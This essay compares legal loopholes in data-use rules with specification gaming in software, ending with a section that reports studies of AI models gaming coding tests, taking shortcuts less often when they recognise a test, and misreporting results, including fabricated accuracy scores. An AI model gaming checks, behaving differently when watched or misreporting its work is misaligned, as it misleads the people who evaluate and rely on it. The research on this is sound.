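# Can Legal Definitions of Permitted Data Uses Resist Loopholes? A Comparison with the Specification Problem in Software

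## What a permitted-use rule contains and what counts as a loophole

Much of the law on personal data works by listing permitted uses. A permitted-use rule is a clause in a statute, regulation or contract that sets out what a holder of personal data, such as a phone company, hospital or app developer, may do with it. Many of these rules rest on purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. For example, a pharmacy that records an address to deliver a prescription may not use it to sell life insurance.

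Organisations subject to permitted-use rules often stand to gain or lose money depending on how a single word is interpreted, and some of them look for loopholes. A loophole is a use that fits the words of a rule but defeats its aim. Software engineers face a similar problem. A program follows its instructions whether or not they express what the programmer meant, and a system that learns by maximising a score will sometimes raise it in a way that nobody wanted.

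### Six parts of one clause

Suppose a statute says that "a provider may use location data to deliver the service requested and to keep it secure," and forbids providers to use location data in any other way. Without that ban, the word "may" would restrict nobody. The evident aim is to let people get directions or call a taxi without handing over a record of their movements.

In this clause, the actor is the provider, the data category is location data, the act is use, and the purpose is delivering the service. The word "requested" adds the condition that the customer must have asked for the service. The part about security works as an exception, because it allows a use that no customer requested. Each of these parts leaves room for a loophole.

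| Part | Words | A use that fits the words and defeats the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "a provider" | A sister company that offers the public no service, and so is not a provider, gathers the same data through code inside the app. |
| Data category | "location data" | The provider reads the names of nearby wifi networks, which give away a home address, and classes them as technical data. |
| Act | "use" | The provider stores every journey for ten years, on the view that storing is not using. |
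| Purpose | "to deliver the service" | The terms describe the product as "maps and relevant local offers", so advertising by location becomes part of delivery. |
| Condition | "requested" | The app treats one tap on "Start" as a request for every service the company runs. |
| Exception | "to keep it secure" | The provider tracks all customers round the clock so that a login from an unusual place will stand out. |

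A provider can exploit the terms for actor, data category and act by arguing that its conduct falls outside them and so outside the ban, or the terms for purpose, condition and exception by arguing that its conduct falls within them and is therefore permitted. Changing a definition to close a loophole can cause other problems. If the legislature widens "location data" to include wifi names, the ban covers more, but the permission to collect location data for security also extends to wifi names. Narrowing "deliver the service" could stop an honest map company from using yesterday's journeys, which it may need to predict today's traffic. The word "it" can grammatically refer to either the service or the data, so a provider can choose whichever reading justifies more tracking.

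### Loophole, violation, gap and compromise

Lawyers usually describe a loophole as a conflict between the letter and the spirit of a law. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) says a precise definition is hard to give, but suggests that a loophole is some vagueness or ambiguity in a rule, or a conflict between two rules, that a person can exploit against the spirit of the law. Buzas (2017), in *Evading international law*, uses the narrower idea of evasion, which means deliberately complying with the letter of a law while violating its purpose. In one example, Britain arranged in 2001 to station immigration officers at Prague airport, where they turned back likely asylum seekers, most of them Roma. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside the country of their nationality. The people stopped in Prague had not left theirs, so they fell outside the definition,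 and British courts accepted that reading. Buzas calls such conduct a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation.

The intent part of that definition is hard to apply to software, because nobody can question a game-playing program about its motives. The broader definition of a loophole does not include intent.

A plain violation breaks the words of the rule. If the provider mines its customers' journeys for tips on which shares to buy, no reading of the clause permits it, and the provider can only hope that nobody finds out. A loophole can be used openly. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, stress that the manoeuvres they study generally need no deception, and that a lawyer who failed to recommend one might well be guilty of malpractice. For example, many American states forbid a corporation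 to reimburse an officer whom a court holds liable for breaching duties to that corporation. But the corporation may often buy the officer insurance against the same liability, and the insurer has on occasion been the corporation's own subsidiary. In data law, a company that has redefined its service to include "relevant local offers" says so publicly in its privacy policy.

A gap, by contrast, is a case on which the drafters had no view. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, gives several innocent reasons why a statute may be unclear, including that Congress did not anticipate the situation. Suppose the provider uses old journeys to train a program that forecasts traffic. The drafters of the location clause may never have thought of this use, and the clause's aim does not clearly settle whether it is permitted. The forecast helps the drivers whose journeys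 went into it, but the program also remains in use after the service they asked for has ended. Legal philosophers call this exposure of general words to unforeseen cases "open texture". A gap becomes a loophole when someone uses it to do what the drafters were trying to prevent.

Vagueness can also be deliberate. Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staff members why statutes end up ambiguous. Of these, 99% named the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% a wish to leave the decision to an agency. Respondents could name several reasons, so the figures show how familiar each reason is to drafters, not how many vague clauses it accounts for. Still, they suggest that not every unclear word is a drafting error.

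Suppose consumer groups wanted "keep it secure" to mean blocking intruders, industry wanted it to cover scoring customers for fraud risk, and the bill passed only because its wording didn't settle the question. A provider that scores its customers would then be taking one side of a dispute the legislature postponed, rather than defeating the clause's aim, because the legislature had no single aim on the point. Drafters seem willing to postpone only some questions. In the same survey, 99% said that drafters mean agencies to fill in the details of implementation, but only 28% said this of major policy questions. By that measure, drafters might plausibly leave the technical meaning of "secure" open. The legislature would probably prefer to decide for itself whether advertising may pay for the service, although some of the staff admitted that agreement on big questions is sometimes impossible.

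The discussion so far treats a loophole as a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose, but law professor Leo Katz thinks this usual account is wrong. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Katz points to believers whose religion forbids lending at interest. Some have arranged for the borrower to sell the lender a valuable object and buy it back later at a higher price. They do not think God drafted the commandment carelessly, so careless drafting cannot be the general explanation of loopholes. This is a strong argument about where loopholes come from, but a weaker objection to describing them as mismatches, because we can still identify data uses that satisfy a rule's wording and frustrate its purpose, whatever their origin. The argument does give reason to doubt that better drafting would eliminate loopholes, and formal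 results from Katz and Sandroni support that doubt.

### Rules and standards

"Delete location records after 30 days" is a rule, and "Keep location records no longer than is reasonable" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before people act, while a court or regulator decides a standard's content afterwards, when reviewing what they did.

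Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also insists that how much detail a law contains is separate from when its content is decided. A rule can be crude, with a 30-day limit for everything, or elaborate, with limits of 30 days for journeys, seven for searches and 90 where the customer has reported a theft. People who call for more precise data law may therefore want either earlier decisions or finer distinctions, and a legislature can supply one without the other.

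Both the rule and the standard can be exploited. The provider could get around the 30-day rule by copying each record into a new file on day 29 to restart the period. That trick would probably fail under the standard, since few judges would find it reasonable. But the provider can keep the records for years while its lawyers argue that years are reasonable, and a ruling against it comes after the harm. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* (Buell, 2011) describes the same problem in laws that carry penalties. Such laws can show people how to change their conduct to escape them. Lawmakers who respond with narrow rules must keep writing new ones and may still lag behind the evasion, while broad standards cover people who deserve no punishment and give enforcers too much discretion.

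The invented clause mixes rule-like and standard-like terms. A legislature could turn "location data" into a rule by attaching a list of the data it covers, but "to keep it secure" is effectively a standard.

### The boat that would not race

A specification is a written statement of what a program or trained model is supposed to do. It can be a document in ordinary English, a set of tests the program has to pass, or a reward function, which is a formula that scores a learning system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designers' goal.

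OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) provides the standard example. Researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing, but the program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

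This is specification gaming, which means satisfying a specification as written without achieving what its author wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame how people specify the task, not the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained to maximise a numerical reward. The boat is an example of both. A programmer who passes tests by typing in the expected answers is gaming a specification but not reward hacking.

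Another example from Krakovna and colleagues resembles statutory drafting. Designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues remark that it is easy to miss one of these requirements. Engineers call a change that closes a known gap a patch, and adding wifi names to a definition of location data is also a patch.

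Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, argue that regulations have much the same structure as reward functions, with measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and often only a partial statement of what the institution intended. The law has one advantage, which is that a court can refuse to allow conduct that exploits a rule's wording, while the points counter in CoastRunners awarded points for every target. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that judges have tested methods of interpretation and precedents for dealing with ambiguity, and that current approaches to AI alignment generally lack equally robust tools for interpreting their own specifications. But a company with lawyers will try to make its data use look like one the rule was meant to permit, whereas the boat in CoastRunners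 made no effort to look as if it were racing.

Not every surprising route to a goal is a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. They admit they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Katz and Sandroni find the boundary between circumvention and ordinary legal planning just as fluid. A provider that learns to give good directions from a rough position, because using exact positions brings legal trouble, has also found an unplanned way to satisfy the clause, and its customers benefit.

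### Better words or less need for them

Writers of permitted-use rules therefore face two questions. Can the wording be precise enough to exclude unwanted uses without blocking honest ones? And can defaults or system design achieve part of this better than wording can?

If a phone's default setting withholds its position from every app until the owner decides otherwise, a provider will find it harder to claim that a tap on "Start" was a request. A stronger design has the phone work out the route itself and never send its position to the provider. The provider then has no location data, so the meanings of "use" and "secure" no longer matter. This works for maps, but a taxi company has to know where to send the car, so the wording of the clause still matters there.

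## Why a written rule falls short of its aim: the arguments from law and from computer science

The idea that no wording can settle every case in advance came to law from the philosophy of language. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued against the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. Ogleznev (2022) reconstructs his argument in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. To check conclusively that a ring is gold, we would need a complete definition of gold, one that covers every circumstance in which the word might apply. Nobody can supply one, because a new circumstance can always turn up. For example, a metal might pass every known chemical test for gold but also give off a new kind of radiation.

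Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. A drafter can reduce vagueness by making a rule more exact, for example by stating whether "location data" includes the names of wifi networks. Open texture remains however exact the rule is, because nobody can list the sensors that engineers have yet to invent. Waismann made an exception for mathematics, whose concepts are closed, so no later discovery can put the definition of a whole number in doubt.

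The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann conflates what a word means with what we know, and seems to treat definitions as the only way to set the limits of a word's use. People do use many words consistently without defining them. But that is less reassuring in data law, where a company can profit from disputing a usage that everyone else shares.

### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane, and somebody has to decide. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

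Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) borrows Waismann's phrase "open texture", but its chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* also attributes the need for later decisions to two handicaps that all legislators share, ignorance of fact and "indeterminacy of aim". A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet is worth the loss of cars. If it never thought about children in electric toy cars, it has not decided whether quiet is also worth the loss of their fun, so it has no aim on this point for the rule's words to express.

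The invented location clause has a similar gap. If a hiker went missing, the map provider could help rescuers by looking up the hiker's last position. That lookup would hardly count as delivering the directions the hiker requested, and it would do nothing for the security of the service. If the legislature had never considered rescues, it would not have weighed them against privacy.

Scholars disagree about how much of this comes from language. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, concludes that Waismann and Hart used the term "open texture" for different phenomena. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. The dispute matters to drafters because, if language were the only problem, a technical vocabulary with tight definitions would remove much of it. Hart's point about aims would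 probably still hold, since definitions cannot settle a question that the legislature has not decided.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. His example was a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban on vehicles covered it without asking what the ban was for.

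Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, finds a clearer conflict between words and good sense in *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but none for murder. The majority and the dissent agreed that the plain words gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. Everyone understood the words, so the conflict did not come from the penumbra of cases where a word's meaning is unclear.

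Schauer still rejects Fuller's conclusion that words never settle anything by themselves. The truck raises a question only because it is a vehicle, and nobody would question a bed of poppies planted as a memorial. Loopholes can exist only if Schauer is right. If purpose alone determined what the words covered, a use that defeated the purpose could never fit the words, and Palmer would have had no argument from the wording.

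### What precision costs

Open texture limits what precision can achieve, but legislatures usually stop well short of that limit because working out a rule's content in advance takes research and negotiation. Kaplow's 1992 article explains when that effort is worthwhile. A standard takes less effort to enact, but a rule makes each later case easier because people and courts can look up the answer instead of working it out. Precision is therefore worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

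Suppose a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit each time it is applied, while a standard costs 10 units to write and 5 each time. The rule is cheaper overall from the 23rd case onward. Ten cases would cost 110 units under the rule and 60 under the standard, but a thousand would cost 1,100 under the rule and 5,010 under the standard. A phone company makes the same few decisions about location records millions of times, which is a good reason to have rules for those decisions.

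These figures leave out the harm that each kind of law fails to prevent. If companies game the rule so that each case does 3 units more harm than it would under the standard, the rule's total rises to 100 + 4n and the break-even point moves to 90 cases. With 4 units of extra harm per case, the rule's total is always higher than the standard's. The extra harm per case may also grow with the number of cases, because a business with millions of records has more reason to pay someone to look for a gap.

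Under the test in Hart's chapter, which does not depend on counting cases, a rule works well where one feature of the conduct nearly always outweighs everything else about it. Killing is the simplest example, because its justifications are few and fairly easy to describe. Taking reasonable care is at the other extreme, because what counts as careful varies too much with the situation. This test favors a flat ban on publishing the names of a clinic's patients, but not a fixed list of steps for keeping data secure.

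### Loopholes that nobody overlooked

Leo Katz looks to the theory of voting for a general explanation of loopholes, and rejects careless drafting as one. One majority of voters can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and yet another Z to X, so whoever decides the order of the votes can steer the result. Katz sees a similar weakness in laws that weigh several considerations at once, and compares the lawyer who arranges a transaction to the person who decides the order of the votes. If he is right, spending more on drafting would not help.

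For example, a legislature that cares about customers' choice, public benefit and the risk of exposure might rank three uses of location data by each criterion.

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' choice | Selling named journeys to shops that customers picked | Giving detailed journeys to medical researchers, with an opt-out | Giving traffic totals to city planners |
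| Public benefit | Medical researchers | City planners | Shops |
| Low risk of exposure | City planners | Shops | Medical researchers |

The law lets a company replace one use of data with another if at least two of three considerations (choice, public benefit and risk) favour the change. A company that supplies city planners cannot switch directly to supplying shops, because public benefit and risk both count against it. But it can switch to supplying medical researchers, which choice and public benefit favour, and then from researchers to shops, which choice and risk favour. The company can therefore make in two lawful steps a change that the law forbids in one, even though the law's wording is clear.

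The legislature could prevent this by giving one consideration absolute priority. If that were customers' choice, people who click "agree" without reading would have no protection. A judge could also treat the two steps as one. The example shows that a law that weighs several considerations can contain loopholes even when it is carefully drafted, but not that every real statute contains such a cycle. "Unavoidable" also seems too strong, since a legislature can avoid the problem by accepting a cruder law.

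### A precise score that can still mislead

The game in which a boat circled a lagoon instead of racing had a precise scoring rule. Nobody could dispute how many points a target was worth, so open texture cannot explain the boat's behavior. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a precise score like this can lead a system away from its intended goal.

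They compare two reward functions, one for what the designer really wants and one for the proxy. A policy is a complete way of behaving, which fixes the action in every situation or the probability of each action. A policy's value J is the total reward it earns on average. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

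In words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

A pair of reward functions can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. If one is trivial, it gives every policy the same score, so it misleads no one but offers no guidance. If the two are equivalent, they rank all policies in the same order, so the designer has captured the whole aim. A drafter hopes for something in between, a simpler text that ignores some differences in ranking but never reverses one.

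Skalse and colleagues proved that no such middle ground exists over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. If two non-trivial reward functions form an unhackable pair, they are equivalent. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum, or to those that rarely randomise, does not change this result. However, they found that useful middle-ground proxies do exist over a finite set of policies.

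### Three uses scored by text and by aim

A small example shows why the number of options matters so much. A regulator scores three uses of location data by how well each fits the text of a permission, and we also know how well each serves the permission's aim.

| Use | Score by the text | Score by the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for the customer | 2 | 10 |
| Traffic forecasts from pooled journeys | 1 | 6 |
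| Adverts based on where the customer goes | 1 | 0 |

Directions get full marks under the text. Forecasts and adverts get half marks, because the words neither clearly include nor clearly exclude them. If the company must put all its records to just one of these three uses, the text never ranks a worse use above a better one, although it scores forecasts and adverts equally and the aim does not. The text and the aim are therefore an unhackable pair, even though the text is much cruder.

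If the company can divide its records among the uses in any proportion, it could send one record in five to directions and the rest to adverts. This split scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 by the text and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 by the aim. A company that switches to it from using all its records for forecasts raises its score by the text from 1 to 1.2, but lowers its score by the aim from 6 to 2.

Better drafting reduces the damage but does not end it. If the legislature rewrites the text so that forecasts score 1.5, that split no longer beats them. But a company that sends 55% of its records to directions and 45% to adverts scores 1.55 by the text, which is higher than forecasts, and 5.5 by the aim, which is slightly lower. The loophole closes only if forecasts score exactly 1.6, because the aim places them six-tenths of the way from adverts to directions and the text must do the same.

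*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem for finite lists by adding a condition it left out. With only two uses to compare, a text can agree with the aim, tie the uses or reverse them, but there is no useful option in between. A third use doesn't help if it is a blend of the first two. Formally, the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. Three separate uses meet this condition. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. If the text gave adverts 1.5 and forecasts 1, for example, the company could exploit it without splitting anything.

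Critics think the definition is too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but notes its strictness. Skalse and colleagues largely agree. A single reversal makes a pair hackable, no matter how small the loss is or how unlikely anyone is to find the reversal. In the example, the redrafted text, which loses half a point, counts as hackable just like the original, which loses four. They suggest ignoring reversals below a chosen size, which would be a sensible test for statutes too. The arithmetic also fits a regulator's scored audit better than a lawsuit, because courts give verdicts rather than averages.

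Still, the theorem sharpens Hart's argument. Hart thought that legislators could settle every case in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew them all. Skalse and colleagues study roughly such finite worlds and show that a simplified proxy still fails if the system can mix its options freely. A legislature that knew all the facts could write down its whole aim, but a shorter version could still fail.

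### Contracts that leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) combines the legal and computational arguments. Economists call an enforceable agreement a "complete contingent contract" if it specifies what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

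Some of their reasons for incompleteness are familiar from Hart and Kaplow: people cannot think of everything, and writing down what they do think of costs money. Others are new. A court may be unable to verify that an event happened, or the parties may prefer to let a third party fill the gap later, when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts for most of these reasons in the design of reward functions, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) fairly describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework, but their work also offers some practical advice.

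Measuring more can make things worse if it draws effort away from what is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to test, so a fixed salary may be better. In data law, inspectors can check whether a company deleted its records on time far more easily than they can check what it inferred from them beforehand. Heavy fines for late deletion might lead the company to move its best privacy staff to deletion and neglect the inferences.

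In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a version of this for AI systems. Let w be the importance of some quality to the designer, and r the reward the evaluation gives for it. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the evaluation rather than the designer's aims drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if a measured quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.8, the weights are 1 and 0.2. Because effort is limited, the system puts too little of it into qualities the evaluation does not measure.

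The result depends heavily on its assumptions, since the distortion would vanish if λ were zero. But the assumptions are plausible for systems that people train by scoring them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly treats reward hacking as a natural consequence of compressing rich values into simpler scores, rather than as a collection of local bugs.

### Where the analogy breaks

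Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The reward function has no term for vases, so when a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract had the same terms would walk around the vase. The worker knows the employer might deduct the cost or fire them for carelessness, and would probably feel bad about breaking it anyway. Courts and customs supply terms that the written contract lacks.

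A program has no such background unless someone adds it. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described the programmer as "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver" (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*).

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers comply. Without the precedents and methods of interpretation that guide judges, the model can apply "minimize harm" narrowly in one case and broadly in the next. To reduce this inconsistency, the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles and, separately, gave the judging models instructions on how to interpret them. Across 5,000 scenarios drawn from a dataset of real chatbot conversations, both changes made a panel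 of models agree more often. The experiment shows that developers can build some of law's tools for handling ambiguity into software, although a whole panel can still agree on a reading that defeats a principle's aim.

This machinery does not always work for law. Schauer notes that legal systems can differ in how strictly they follow the letter of a rule, and a court that always followed it strictly would be little better than a points counter. Companies also differ. A hospital whose staff care about patients' privacy may need few explicit rules against harmful side effects, while a data broker that makes its money selling location data may behave as though λ were close to 1.

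A more basic difference is that a legislature's aim may be incomplete. Skalse and colleagues assume a true reward function that ranks every policy, and the table above likewise gave traffic forecasts 6 points out of 10 for serving the aim. No legislature publishes such a number, and if Hart is right, the legislature may never have formed a view on forecasts. A court that ruled on them would then be completing the aim, and nobody could show by calculation that its ruling was wrong.

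### Changing the words and changing the options

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise rewards must, in practice, prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling how the system optimises. Applied to data law, their result about software suggests that refining a rule's text and reducing the set of possible uses are different remedies.

Refining the text changes how each use scores but leaves the company with the same options, which is why raising the score for forecasts from 1 to 1.5 reduced the loss but did not prevent it. The alternative is to remove an option. Suppose the customer's phone works out directions itself and sends the company only pooled traffic counts, so that nobody at the company can target adverts by location. The only uses left are directions and forecasts, in any mixture. Any text that scores directions above forecasts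 now puts all the mixtures in the same order as the aim does, so even the original crude scores of 2 and 1 are good enough.

A statutory ban on adverts differs from the phone's design because the company would still hold the records, and could still run the adverts and claim they were "relevant local offers". The ban might work almost as well as the design if detection were certain and the fines large, but it would work much less well where enforcement is weak.

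Removing options also rules out some beneficial uses. If a phone never sends its position, rescuers cannot find a missing hiker through the map provider. Designers can also misjudge the options they leave in place. Pooled traffic counts may look harmless, but on a lane with one house they can reveal a single household's movements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers systems with the right reward but a faulty picture of how the world responds to their actions. It finds that the conditions that make a safe proxy possible on a finite list of options give no comparable guarantee for these systems.

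## What optimising systems do to tests and to regulations

Skalse and colleagues proved that a simplified score can be exploitable, but their theorem doesn't show how often real systems exploit such scores or how long they must search to find a way. The longest record of this is in software, because programmers use tests as specifications and have built several kinds of program that search for ways to pass them.

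### Tests as specifications

A test suite is a set of checks, each of which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a program that should delete location records after 30 days, one test might create a record dated 31 days ago, run the program and confirm that the record is gone. A program that deletes every record would pass. A second test, which confirms that yesterday's record survives, would catch that error, but a program that deletes everything more than two days old would pass both. However many tests the team adds, they cover a finite list of inputs, and a program can pass them all and still give wrong results on other inputs.

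A human programmer would be unlikely to write such a program by accident, but early tools for automatic program repair produced fixes of this kind. GenProg, introduced in 2009, takes a faulty program and its test suite, makes random edits to the code and keeps the versions that pass more tests. One faulty program was supposed to sort a list, but its tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made it return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting a feature also removes its bug, and no test fails if none of them uses the feature.

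The same test suites had served human developers well enough, because those developers wanted the features to work.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical statement of what the program must do and a proof that it does so for every input. A proof assistant, such as the programming language Lean, checks each step. In the talk *Lean* (2026), Leo de Moura, the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite and then proved the code correct for every input. A repair that deletes features could not be proved correct if the statement requires those features.

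Somebody still has to choose the statement to prove. Suppose an engineer requires only that decompressing a compressed file should return the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged provably meets this requirement for every input, but it compresses nothing.

Mathematicians now face this problem regularly, because AI systems produce long formal proofs faster than people can read them. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so people would soon notice the mistake.

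A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis, even if it says something else. A statement can also be accurate but cover less than readers assume. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so the risk is that readers will assume "checked in Lean" means that it did.

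Checking that a formal statement means what was intended can be hard. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones, and calls the successful proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The strictest procedure in Lean's manual compares the proved statement with a trusted version written beforehand, and the comparison is meaningful only if that version is correct.

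A company could use these methods to prove that its advertising program never reads the database table called "locations". The proof would still hold if the program read another table of wifi names, which can also reveal where people are. Governments that translate statutes into code face the same kind of gap.

### How often language models game coding tests

Developers train many current coding models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing hidden tests. Researchers then measure how often the models pass the tests without solving the problem.

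*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two recent Anthropic models on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut built in. Claude Opus 5.5 took the shortcut in about 30% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%, mostly on two tasks. When one honeypot's instructions opened with a sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

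This makes the low average harder to interpret, because if Fable 5.2 can recognise a honeypot without being told, its rate may be higher in ordinary work than in tests. Some of its descriptions of its own solutions also gave numbers materially different from those in the code, which at first made peralice suspect a bug in the grading. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But they fit a broader report, which Cawley (2026) covers in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

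Other tests use problems with no honest solution, so any pass must be a hack. In September 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that Anthropic had extended its safety testing to impossible tasks, among others. Anthropic published a system card, or safety document, with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the notes on that document in *Section 4a*, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the instructions discouraged hacking. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, discouraging hacking reduced the rate only from 45.0% to 37.5%.

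The added instruction resembles an anti-avoidance rule, which forbids arrangements made to escape a law while complying with its wording. It helped, especially with the newer model, but a fifth of the problems still ended in a hack.

Exploit rates can be much lower where an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 somewhat older models 40 separate tasks each, such as processing data and searching logs, plus 35 chains in which later tasks depended on earlier ones. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its basic design and initial training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, exploited the tests in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause of the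 exploits, but the comparison isn't conclusive because other parts of their later training also differed.

In one of Thaman's episodes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to process some data, train a small prediction program and report the program's accuracy. The automatic checker confirmed only that the report contained three accuracy scores and that a file for the program existed. The model read the checker's code, invented plausible scores and submitted an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's reasoning included some explicit rationale.

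Thaman also tried removing opportunities for exploits, for example by blocking access to files that held the answers. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from roughly 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before.

Models seem to look for ways to cheat even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models, Claude Opus 4.8 and eight from Chinese companies, on 20 problems from three large software projects. Gui chose problems that models solve only some of the time, blocked the internet and deleted every trace of the published fixes. Nearly every model still searched for the fixes, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and some searched well beyond the project's own files. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in badly built training environments where the answer could be found.

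Gui counts attempts, and the count depends on debatable classifications. An engineer might look through a computer's installed software for innocent reasons, yet Gui's scheme places such searches in its most serious category. None of these studies shows how often models cheat in everyday work, because each used tasks that make cheating tempting or easy to detect. But Gui and Thaman both found more exploitation on harder tasks, including from models that showed almost none on Thaman's standard tasks. If companies behave similarly, the rules most at risk are those that are expensive to follow honestly, such as a duty to delete someone's data from every backup.

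### Real regulations with the amendments taken out

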